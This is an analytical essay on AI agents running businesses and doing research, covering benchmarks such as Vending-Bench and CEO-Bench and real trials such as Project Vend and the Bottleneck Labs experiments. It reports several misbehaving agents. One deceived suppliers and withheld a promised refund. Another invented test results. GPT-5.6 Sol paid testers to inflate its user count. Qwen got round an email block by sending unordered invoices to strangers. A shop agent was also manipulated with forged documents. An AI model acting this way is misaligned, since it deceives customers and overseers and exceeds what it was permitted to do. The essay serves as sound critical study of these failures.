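Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs built one of the first long tests of an AI in business, *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, the agent assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, tried to stock goods that weren't there yet, and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Such breakdowns usually didn't occur when the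 model's memory filled up, so that can't be the main explanation.

Later models made more money but behaved worse. In early 2026 Andon Labs reported that, in the second version of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 over a simulated year. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and misled suppliers to get better prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

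In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) object that the language model playing a supplier in Vending-Bench can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. Their simulation, built at Princeton University, relies almost entirely on fixed mathematical rules. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run stops. The agent writes Python programs that call 34 tools, which let it set prices, buy advertising, fund development, add server capacity, negotiate with large customers and post on a simulated social network. It can also query a database of 19 tables, including subscriptions, support tickets and the cash ledger.

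The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden curve giving the lowest quality he will accept at each price. He subscribes if the price is within his budget and the quality he perceives is at least as high as the curve requires. The simulator also uses the gap between the two to update his satisfaction every day:

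$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\left(Q_t - Q^{\text{req}}(C_t)\right)$$

Here *S* is the customer's satisfaction on day *t*, *Q* is the quality the customer perceives, and *Q*<sup>req</sup> is the quality the customer requires at the current price *C*. The constant λ sets how much of yesterday's satisfaction carries over. If λ is high, satisfaction falls slowly during a few days of outages and recovers just as slowly. The agent can't see *S* or the curve, and has to infer them from cancellations, support tickets and complaints. By the time these appear, unhappy customers have already begun to damage the company's reputation. This damage reduces the number of new customers and can spread to related groups.

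The market also gets harder because competitors occasionally raise the quality that customers expect. Part of each increase is a random 20% to 50% of all the improvement the agent has made so far. For an agent that has raised quality by 10 points, this part adds 2 to 5 points at once. Competitors are slower to copy improvements aimed at a single customer group. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 spent almost 90% of their development money on such improvements, compared with 10% for Kimi K2.6 and 43% for the remaining models.

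### What the CEO-Bench scores mean

Chen and colleagues gave each model three attempts. Of the ten models in their results table, only Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 finished any run with more than the starting $1 million. Their best runs ended at $27.8 million and $21.3 million, respectively. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in its other two runs. Five models went bankrupt every time, and Grok 4.20 never got past day 37. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* adds a June result for Claude Fable 5, whose best run ended at $47.15 million. One of Fable's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and in the other two Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests.

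A July revision has much lower figures for the best runs: $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5, $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8. A change in the simulator's rules may account for some of the drop. Chen and colleagues give two inconsistent equations for the effect of a tight usage limit. One subtracts a penalty from the quality a customer perceives, while the other scales down all of that quality, towards zero if the customer gets only a fraction of what they need. The inconsistency looks like it was left over from a rule change that increased the penalty for restricting customers to save on computing. Chance may account for the rest of the drop, since each model had only three attempts and the same model can earn $20 million once and go bankrupt twice. All the attempts also used the same random seed, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would do in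 a different market.

A fixed rule without any language model earned $15.8 million. It keeps prices and usage limits constant, concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. Three models beat it in the June figures, but none did in the July figures. This reflects badly on the models, though less than it seems to, because Chen and colleagues tried different settings of the rule and reported the best. In effect, the rule had many attempts at running NovaMind, whereas a founder wouldn't know the best settings in advance. Still, the comparison shows that a company in this simulation can do well without adapting to most of the changes around it, which weakens the benchmark's claim to test adaptation.

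Scoring by cash can also rank a company that lost all its customers above one that kept them. In its $27.8 million run, Opus 4.8 acquired customers quickly, then switched to cutting costs and collecting the remaining revenue, and had no customers left by about the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.5 kept its customers throughout but earned less. A board that had hired a chief executive to build a company would probably prefer GPT-5.5's result.

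The agents' methods were often impressive. On day 77, Opus 4.8 wrote its own simulation of how groups of subscribers would renew or leave, and used it to forecast cash under scenarios from disastrous to optimistic. GPT-5.5 searched its negotiation records and found that it had lost 403 of 413 prospects in one group, after offers averaging about $40. Few human executives would do such analysis themselves, and neither agent needed a human-like sense of what customers want to do it. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly cut spending after setbacks. It survived all three runs, but its best one ended with $390,000.

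Chen and colleagues also tried to measure what the better models did differently. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 put a larger share of their advertising money into the channel that worked best for each group, whereas most models put in less than the 20% expected from choosing among the five channels at random. The stronger models' early cash forecasts were also more accurate. Other measures are crude. The researchers treated frequent use of the word "if" as a sign of planning, and an early appearance of the word "competitor" in an agent's files as a sign that it had noticed a competitor.

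The harness also affected the results. At the start of every simulated week, it cleared the agent's history and kept only the instructions and a memory file that the agent could edit, so the test measures memory by the quality of the agent's notes. Agents acted less often and earned less in Claude Code and Codex, which are harnesses meant for programming. Shortening the simulation to 50 days didn't help most models, and only GPT-5.5 made a profit. That result is hard to interpret because spending on growth may not pay for itself within 50 days, whoever runs the company.

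Of the competences listed above, CEO-Bench is good at testing how a model sets priorities, manages money and picks up weak signals. Its negotiations cover only price and plan. It barely tests judging people, since none of the 34 tools is for hiring, dismissing or talking to staff, and the customers are simulated with formulas. It also hardly tests everyday knowledge, because it reduces the product to a single quality number, so a model wouldn't score lower for not knowing that coffee spills from a tilted cup. Chen and colleagues chose the single number because they couldn't find a reliable way to evaluate ideas for changing a product, and they left out fundraising, security and legal compliance to keep costs down.

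The paper doesn't report a human score, so nobody can tell whether $27.8 million would be good for a person. Its rough estimate of the most any strategy could earn is $2.2 billion, but that assumes prices close to the highest customers will pay, which no executive could know in advance. The published results also predate GPT-6 Astra.

### Real money and real customers

Real businesses test what these simulations leave out. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and messaged customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge. Anthropic concluded in *Project Vend* (2025) that it would not hire Claudius.

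Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but passed up obvious profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It stocked tungsten cubes after one employee asked for one, and sold them below cost. For a time it told customers to send payment to an account it had made up. Employees also talked it into many discounts. When one pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it offered them again within days.

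At the end of March, it described a conversation about restocking with somebody at Andon Labs who did not exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it said it would deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees told it that a language model couldn't do that, it sent several messages to Anthropic's security staff.

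Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the shop did better in its second phase. Newer Claude models ran it with improved search, a customer database and records of what each item had cost. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic.

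Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, to keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credit rose. Both agents ran on the same model, so the supervisor shared the weakness it was meant to correct. The agents also nearly agreed to buy onions at a fixed price for future delivery, which American law has forbidden since 1958, and offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage. At *The Wall Street Journal*, whose office had a version of the shop, reporters got it to give away most of its stock, partly by showing it forged board documents.

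The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, with AI agents, including its chief executive. He described the result in *Wired* and in his podcast *Shell Game* in 2025. The agent in charge of technology phoned him and falsely reported that user testing had finished and that the app ran 40% faster on phones. Each agent kept a written memory of its own activities, so these false claims, which a person might have forgotten or withdrawn, went into the record, and the agents later treated them as fact.

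Ratliff also had trouble stopping the agents. He once joked that their talk about weekend hikes sounded like a company retreat, and then left. The agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning the retreat, until they used up the computing he had paid for. Meetings worked better once he and a student helper limited how many times each agent could speak. Within a few months the company had a working product, an app that wastes time on the internet in place of its user.

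A company called Bottleneck Labs has since given agents more freedom, and has published two unreviewed reports of its own experiments. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol a live iPhone app, a computer and $350 for 24 hours, with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. The agent improved the code but could not find a way to advertise. Bot detection kept it off some websites, and a fault in the bank's software prevented it from using its card. To raise the number of users, it then spent $99.50 on a service that supplies paid testers, and encouraged the testers to buy the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours. The app ended with 66 users, five more than at the start, and no new revenue.

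The same agent handled one relationship well. Before trying to promote the app in a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, it asked the founder for permission, and he agreed. When a bot check stopped the agent from posting, it asked him to post for it, and he agreed to that too.

Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI models $300, a computer and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Together the agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They spent about $360 of the money and used roughly $2,800 worth of computing. Muse, Meta's model, chose to stay idle for over 40 hours straight. Grok collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a web forum and offered them help with their résumés. One recipient complained publicly of getting about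 three emails a day.

Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's public software projects for faults. When email providers blocked it for sending too much email, it switched to Stripe, a payment service that emails invoices on a seller's behalf. It sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered before Bottleneck Labs stopped it and cancelled all the invoices.

The lack of revenue is weak evidence of incompetence. Few people could start a business with $300 and earn money from strangers within three days, and there was no human group for comparison. The agents also had instructions to make money quickly, with no stated limits. Their response to being blocked is more informative, because an employee with the same instructions would know not to bill strangers.

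### Which failures came from missing knowledge

Few of these failures trace back to some fact about how objects look, move or feel, which suggests that a lack of everyday perceptual knowledge is not the main obstacle.

| Agent | Failure | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Vending-Bench | Tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived | Common sense about deliveries |
| Claude Opus 4.7, CEO-Bench | Kept cutting spending after setbacks | Strategy |
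| Claudius | Ignored an offer of $100 for a $15 item | Strategy |
| Claudius | Ended discounts, then brought them back | Memory and resistance to pressure |
| Claudius | Promised to deliver goods in person | Knowledge that it has no body |
| Second-phase shop agents | Nearly signed an illegal onion contract | Legal knowledge |
| *Wall Street Journal* shop | Trusted forged documents | Social understanding |
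| HurumoAI's agents | Reported tests that never took place | Honesty, made worse by memory |
| HurumoAI's agents | Planned a retreat because of a joke | Social understanding |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid testers to raise its user count | Honesty |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Changed the price six times in 12 hours | Strategy |
| Grok 4.5 | Sent job seekers repeated unwanted emails | Social understanding |
| Qwen 3.8 | Billed strangers for unordered work | Honesty |
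| Muse | Stayed idle for over 40 hours | Strategy |

Some of these labels are debatable. "Honesty" covers both GPT-5.6 Sol's plan to buy fake growth and the invented progress report, which may have been an ordinary error by a model that produces plausible text when it has nothing to report. The difference matters for the remedy because checking reports against records would catch the invented tests, but a system looking for a way around its limits may also get around the check.

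Common sense about deliveries is the closest thing in the table to everyday perceptual knowledge. People know from experience that a parcel may not have arrived by breakfast on the day it is due. One model wrongly assumed that a delivery due that day had already arrived, which started a chain of errors that ended the business. A mistake about a cup could matter in a trial plan in the same way. However, the model dates from 2024, and a rule to check the stock before acting would have prevented the error.

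The table can't show that perceptual knowledge is unimportant for running companies in general. People filled Claudius's fridge, NovaMind's product was a number, and the agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiments sold software and online services. An agent running a company that made chairs or cooked meals would have many more chances to make mistakes about physical things, but none of these tests included such a company.

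In several cases, though, the agent had the fact it needed and did the wrong thing anyway. Qwen's reasoning, which Bottleneck Labs recorded, includes the question of whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but Qwen then called the invoice "a legitimate sales action" and sent it. Claudius charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero, which employees could get free from a nearby fridge. It kept that price even after a customer told it about the fridge, which a human shopkeeper would have seen.

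## What designing experiments demands, and how AI systems have done at it

Experimental research has six stages. Scientists choose a question, form rival hypotheses, design a test, run it, interpret the result and revise their hypotheses, often returning to an earlier stage when something goes wrong. The early stages were easy for the hospital's assistant because the hospital had already chosen the question, whether a new drug lowers blood pressure. That question implied the two hypotheses, and medicine has a standard kind of test for such questions. A doctor who notices that the drug works in one clinic and fails in another has none of this help, and must think of possible reasons before she can test any.

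### Searching for hypotheses and for experiments

In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), the psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar described discovery as two searches, one among possible hypotheses and one among possible experiments. Scientists use a hypothesis to decide which experiments are worth running, and a surprising result can lead them to a hypothesis nobody had considered.

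Klahr and Dunbar's evidence came from BigTrak, a toy robot tank that people program by pressing keys. They taught 20 adults to use the robot, then asked them to find out what one more key, marked RPT for "repeat", did. The key takes a number, which sets how many of the previous instructions the robot carries out once more. After RPT 3, for example, the robot repeats its last three instructions. People tend to guess at first that the number sets how many times the robot will repeat something. They can't reach the correct rule by adjusting this guess, because the number has a different role in the correct rule.

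Some adults found the rule by searching their memory for other things a repeat key might do, while others ran programs until they saw a pattern. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, also gave the task to 22 children aged 8 to 11. Only two of the children found the rule, compared with 95% of the adults, although 14 children were certain they had found it. The children kept to the kind of explanation they had started with and didn't check new hypotheses against earlier results.

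In another of these studies, 10 adults listed every hypothesis they could think of before running any programs. Those whose lists didn't include the correct rule could still find it, but only by generalising from their results. An AI assistant that doesn't think of the right hypothesis at first could find it the same way, if it chooses informative experiments and notices what they show.

Adults also make mistakes in choosing experiments. Dunbar and Klahr describe earlier research in which people who got a good outcome tended to keep the suspected cause and change everything else. This makes sense for a manager who wants to keep sales high, but it is a poor way to test whether the suspected cause matters. An AI system trained to get good outcomes might do the same.

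The robot task needs little knowledge of science and offers only one kind of experiment. In real research, scientists also decide how to represent their data and what type of experiment to use. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) treats these decisions as two further searches. For example, the hospital's assistant might plot blood pressure by the hour instead of by the day, or have patients measure it at home.

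### How much a test can be expected to show

A search among experiments needs some way to compare them. One common measure is *expected information gain*, which is how much an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses, before its result is known. Statisticians measure the uncertainty in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of hypothesis *i*. Two equally likely hypotheses give an uncertainty of one bit, and certainty gives zero. The expected information gain is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it:

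$$\mathrm{EIG} = H_{\text{before}} - \sum_{y} P(y)\, H_{\text{after } y}$$

where *y* stands for each possible result and *P*(*y*) for the chance of getting it.

Suppose that two hypotheses are equally likely, and that a test comes out positive 90% of the time if the first is true and 10% of the time if the second is. The overall chance of a positive result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. After a positive result, the probability of the first hypothesis is 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 90%. The remaining uncertainty is

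$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

A negative result leaves the same 0.47 bits of uncertainty, with the two hypotheses swapped, so the test yields an average of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information.

If the test comes out positive 60% of the time under the first hypothesis and 40% under the second, 0.97 bits of uncertainty remain and the gain is only 0.03 bits. Someone would have to run this weaker test about 40 times and go with the majority of the results to be right as often as with one run of the stronger test. A test that comes out positive 90% of the time under both hypotheses gives no information about which one is true, however consistent its results are.

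### What the planner has to know already

To use this formula, a planner has to supply the hypotheses, the possible results, and the probability of each result under each hypothesis. Those probabilities depend on everything that can go wrong in the experiment. If they are wrong, the planner can do the arithmetic correctly and still design a bad test.

Suppose the hospital's assistant expects the trial to come out positive 90% of the time if the drug works and 10% if it doesn't. The drug is a liquid, and many patients spill part of each dose when they drink it at home from a full cup. This lowers the chance of a positive result if the drug works to 50%, so the trial yields about 0.15 bits of information instead of 0.53. After a negative result, the assistant would put the chance that the drug works at 10%, when the correct figure is 36%, and the hospital might abandon a good drug.

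In this case the assistant lacks everyday perceptual knowledge, but recognizing most sources of error in a blood-pressure trial doesn't require it. A cuff of the wrong size gives wrong readings, and some patients have higher blood pressure in a clinic because they're nervous. A badly calibrated monitor makes the same error every time, so repeating the measurement 40 times doesn't reduce it. Medical textbooks cover all of these, so a language model can learn about them by reading. Hypotheses the planner leaves out are harder to deal with, because the formula in effect gives them a probability of zero and no result can raise it.

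A study of psychologists suggests that a lifetime of everyday experience isn't enough to fill in these details. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes a 1993 experiment in which Schraagen asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola compared with Pepsi and another brand. Psychology professors from other fields worked as systematically as specialists in the senses, but other specialists rated these professors' designs much lower, apparently because the designs, though logical, were unlikely to work in practice. The professors presumably knew what cola tastes like, but they lacked practical knowledge of taste experiments.

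Schunn and Anderson asked 10 professors and 30 undergraduates to design experiments to find out why people remember things better when they space out their learning. They concluded that psychologists use many skills that aren't specific to their field, and that bright undergraduates lack many of these skills. So skill at designing experiments is partly general, but people have to learn it and don't get it from ordinary common sense.

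The benchmark *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, 2025) tests how well an agent chooses experiments, with most of the practical difficulties removed. In each of its ten simulated environments, the agent chooses experiments, sees the results and proposes a model of what is going on. It then explains the model to another agent, and its score depends on how much the explanation improves the other agent's predictions. Because the researchers wrote the rules of each environment, they can also calculate the expected information gain of every experiment the agent chooses and compare it with the best of 100 random experiments.

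Gandhi reported that every approach struggled both to choose experiments and to discover models. A simulated environment has no spilled doses or faulty monitors, so a lack of practical knowledge can't explain much of this. The agents were poor at searching and at learning from results. These findings date from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

An assistant can also choose experiments by calculation rather than intuition. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines a language model with Bayesian experiment design, in which a program uses probabilities like those above to select the next experiment. This is an alternative to methods such as asking the language model directly where to look next. The paper leaves out two of BoxingGym's environments because a language model plays the human participants in them. An agent that does well in those two has learned about another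 model's preferences, which is a different skill from finding out how a physical or biological process works.

### Knowledge that laboratories don't write down

Practical knowledge is hardest to acquire when nobody has written it down. The sociologist Harry Collins gave the best-known example in "The TEA Set" (1974), a study of British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had first announced in 1970. Collins found nobody who had built a working copy from published articles alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with someone who had already built one. Advice from a middleman who knew the design but had never made it work was not enough.

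The laboratories kept some of the missing knowledge secret because they were competing. The builders also had some of it without realizing it. For example, the wire between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short, and people who copied the layout of a working laser kept the wire short before anyone understood that its length mattered.

Once someone has noticed a detail like this, they can write it down for an AI to read. Skills of the hand and eye, such as judging by appearance whether cells in a dish are healthy, are harder to write down. Collins's physicists could see and handle things as well as anybody and had advanced training, so everyday perceptual knowledge was clearly not enough to build the laser. That knowledge may still have been necessary, because a visitor who learns by watching a colleague must already understand what she sees.

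Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five biology tasks that together represented a complex procedure. The staff who assessed the results didn't know each participant's group.

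The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks before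 getting stuck.

Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any single language model did. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey tacit knowledge better than text, which fits Collins's findings. But tacit knowledge wasn't the only problem, because the models frequently gave incorrect specialist information on one task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups also did much better than expected on a task that experts had thought would be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

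The trial measured how well beginners can work with a model's advice, not how well a model can design an experiment. An assistant in a hospital or a university would normally write plans for trained staff, who can supply much of the tacit knowledge. It would still need to know which steps often fail, so that its plans don't depend on them.

### Systems that propose and run experiments

Several AI systems now do some stages of research in real laboratories. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on the company's Gemini models. A scientist states the research goal, and a supervisor agent then directs some agents to generate hypotheses and others to criticise and revise them. The system ranks the hypotheses in a tournament and uses the winners to produce new ones.

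*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists medical problems on which researchers have tried the system, including finding existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and explaining how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Scientists tested some of the suggested leukaemia drugs on cells in the laboratory. A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may not help a patient, and the paper warns that people can easily mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a wider discovery.

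In the work on bacteria, Co-Scientist's top hypothesis matched a result that a group at Imperial College London had found but not yet published. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had received an earlier paper by the group that contained part of the idea. The match therefore shows that Co-Scientist can complete an argument that specialists have begun. That is valuable, but it doesn't establish how original the system's ideas are.

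Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the results. *Robin* (2025) describes how the system looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. Robin proposed helping certain cells in the eye clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. Scientists ran the tests, and Robin used the data to decide what to try next. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, worked best of the drugs tested.

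Other researchers had suggested this class of drugs for different eye diseases, including the wet form of macular degeneration. According to the paper, Robin was the first to propose it for the dry form because of its effect on clearing debris. This result, too, comes from cells, not patients. A language model ranked the candidate treatments, and the paper notes that bringing its rankings closer to scientists' judgement might produce good hypotheses more reliably. What the model lacks here is expert judgement, since everyday knowledge is little help in ranking drugs.

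Some drugs that AI helped to find have gone further. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) mentions a project that has reached Phase 2 trials in patients, in which AI selected a protein called TNIK as the target. Experts still have a large role in all of this work. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an overview of AI in science, notes that human experts still oversee both Co-Scientist and Robin.

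In other laboratories, machines also run the experiments. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment in a system called Coscientist. It searched for information, planned chemical reactions and wrote the code that controlled the instruments. People made none of the decisions, but they still had to carry the sample plates between instruments.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, also described in 2023, uses robots to mix and heat powders. AI suggests the recipes and changes them if they fail. Its developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new materials they had asked for. In 2024 a group of chemists led by Josh Leeman re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The automated analysis had misread X-ray patterns and had often mistaken known, disordered materials for new, ordered ones.

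The A-Lab's robots handled the powders well enough to produce samples, so its main failure was in interpreting the results. It lacked the judgement of a crystallographer, who might have seen that the patterns didn't fit. Knowing how powders look and feel wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

### Agents with a whole research project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested almost the whole process in machine learning. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public, so an agent couldn't find the answers online or in its training data. The agent had to answer each question without seeing the paper. The paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing for the conference.

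One question was about the characters, or "personas", that a language model can adopt, and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given new data that differ from the data it was meant for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing for experiments, and full internet access.

The authors rejected both results. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1. But they were impressed by the literature reviews, and said that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also did the engineering, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. People only had to fix a fault in the harness. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

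The trouble began when the first hypotheses ran into difficulties. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly using small or artificial datasets. It then argued that no method of that kind could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". The agent lacked expert judgement about how much evidence it takes to reject an idea. In the earlier example's terms, it treated 60-to-40 tests as though they were 90-to-10 tests. A negative result from a 60-to-40 test only lowers a hypothesis's probability from 50% to 40%, which is no reason to drop it.

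The agents also responded poorly to criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The reviewers never gave a verdict of "accept" in about fifteen rounds. But the agents mostly added qualifications and narrowed their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. The researchers disagree about whether to call this failure to act on the relevant information a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting locked into an idea. The children with the toy robot had a similar problem when they kept to one kind of explanation.

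Both agents also misjudged their resources. They left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents don't understand how much they can do in an hour, because they learned from records of human work. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. If this explanation is right, a fairly human-like idea of time misled the agents. They needed knowledge of their own abilities, which Claudius also lacked when it promised to deliver goods in person.

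Finally, the agents failed to follow some of their instructions. Both papers were longer than the conference allows, so the organisers would have rejected them without a review. One agent never used a paid reviewing tool, although it had been told to. The agents seem to have forgotten these rules, since they had acknowledged some of them early on.

None of the failures came from a lack of everyday perceptual knowledge. But this is weak evidence about science in general, because the experiments took place entirely on computers. An agent that designed experiments on patients or plants would need to know more about the physical world.

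The study has other limits. It covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the AI reviewers, which had no such stake in the outcome, also rejected the papers.

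Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and most of the same problems appeared. This agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing the best one. Newer models may do better, since all of these runs predate the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

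Standard peer review might not have given a more reliable verdict. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

The systems described above divide the work between people and machines differently, but people chose the question or goal in every case.

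| System | Forming hypotheses | Designing the test | Running it | Interpreting the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Co-Scientist | AI | AI and scientists | Scientists | Scientists |
| Robin | AI | AI | Scientists | AI |
| Carnegie Mellon's Coscientist | Not the aim | AI | Machines, with people moving samples | AI |
| A-Lab | AI suggests recipes | AI | Robots | AI, with serious errors |
| Kirgis and colleagues' agents | AI | AI, often badly | AI | AI, with serious errors |

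### What AI companies report about their own research

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their research AI does. The companies collected the figures themselves and have an interest in appearing advanced.

OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which measures how long agents ran, not how much they achieved. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

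OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output. People set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did worst at this kind of work.

Anthropic rated AI involvement in its AI research and development on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is level 4, and means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, doing large parts of it under close direction.

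Claude had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured. A system at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges that such measurements lack a standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

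Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the share of work that AI leads. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June, because Claude was producing so much of it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which describes how the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project is only twice as fast.

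Agents have done best where a fixed score can replace the researcher's judgement. In one Anthropic project, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using guidance from a weaker one, aiming to close the gap between a model trained this way and one trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that its agents closed 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The agents could test each idea by measuring how much of the gap it closed. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such score and had to judge for themselves whether a result was good enough.

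## Solving problems that have no known method

A fixed score is even more useful when nobody knows how to solve the problem. With a score, an agent can try hundreds of ideas, most of them bad, and keep the ones that score well. Without one, somebody has to judge which answers are good, which is hard when the question has never been answered before.

*Creative problem solving* means producing an answer that is new, that works, and that no known procedure would have produced with a feasible amount of computation. The product of two random 50-digit numbers is almost certainly new, but finding it isn't creative, because schoolchildren learn a procedure for it. The limit on computation is necessary because a computer could in principle prove any theorem that has a proof by listing all possible proofs, shortest first, and checking each one. This would usually take longer than the lifetime of the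 universe.

It is easy to mistake a known solution for a new one. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, people had already published the solutions it found. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had listed them as open only because he didn't know of a solution.

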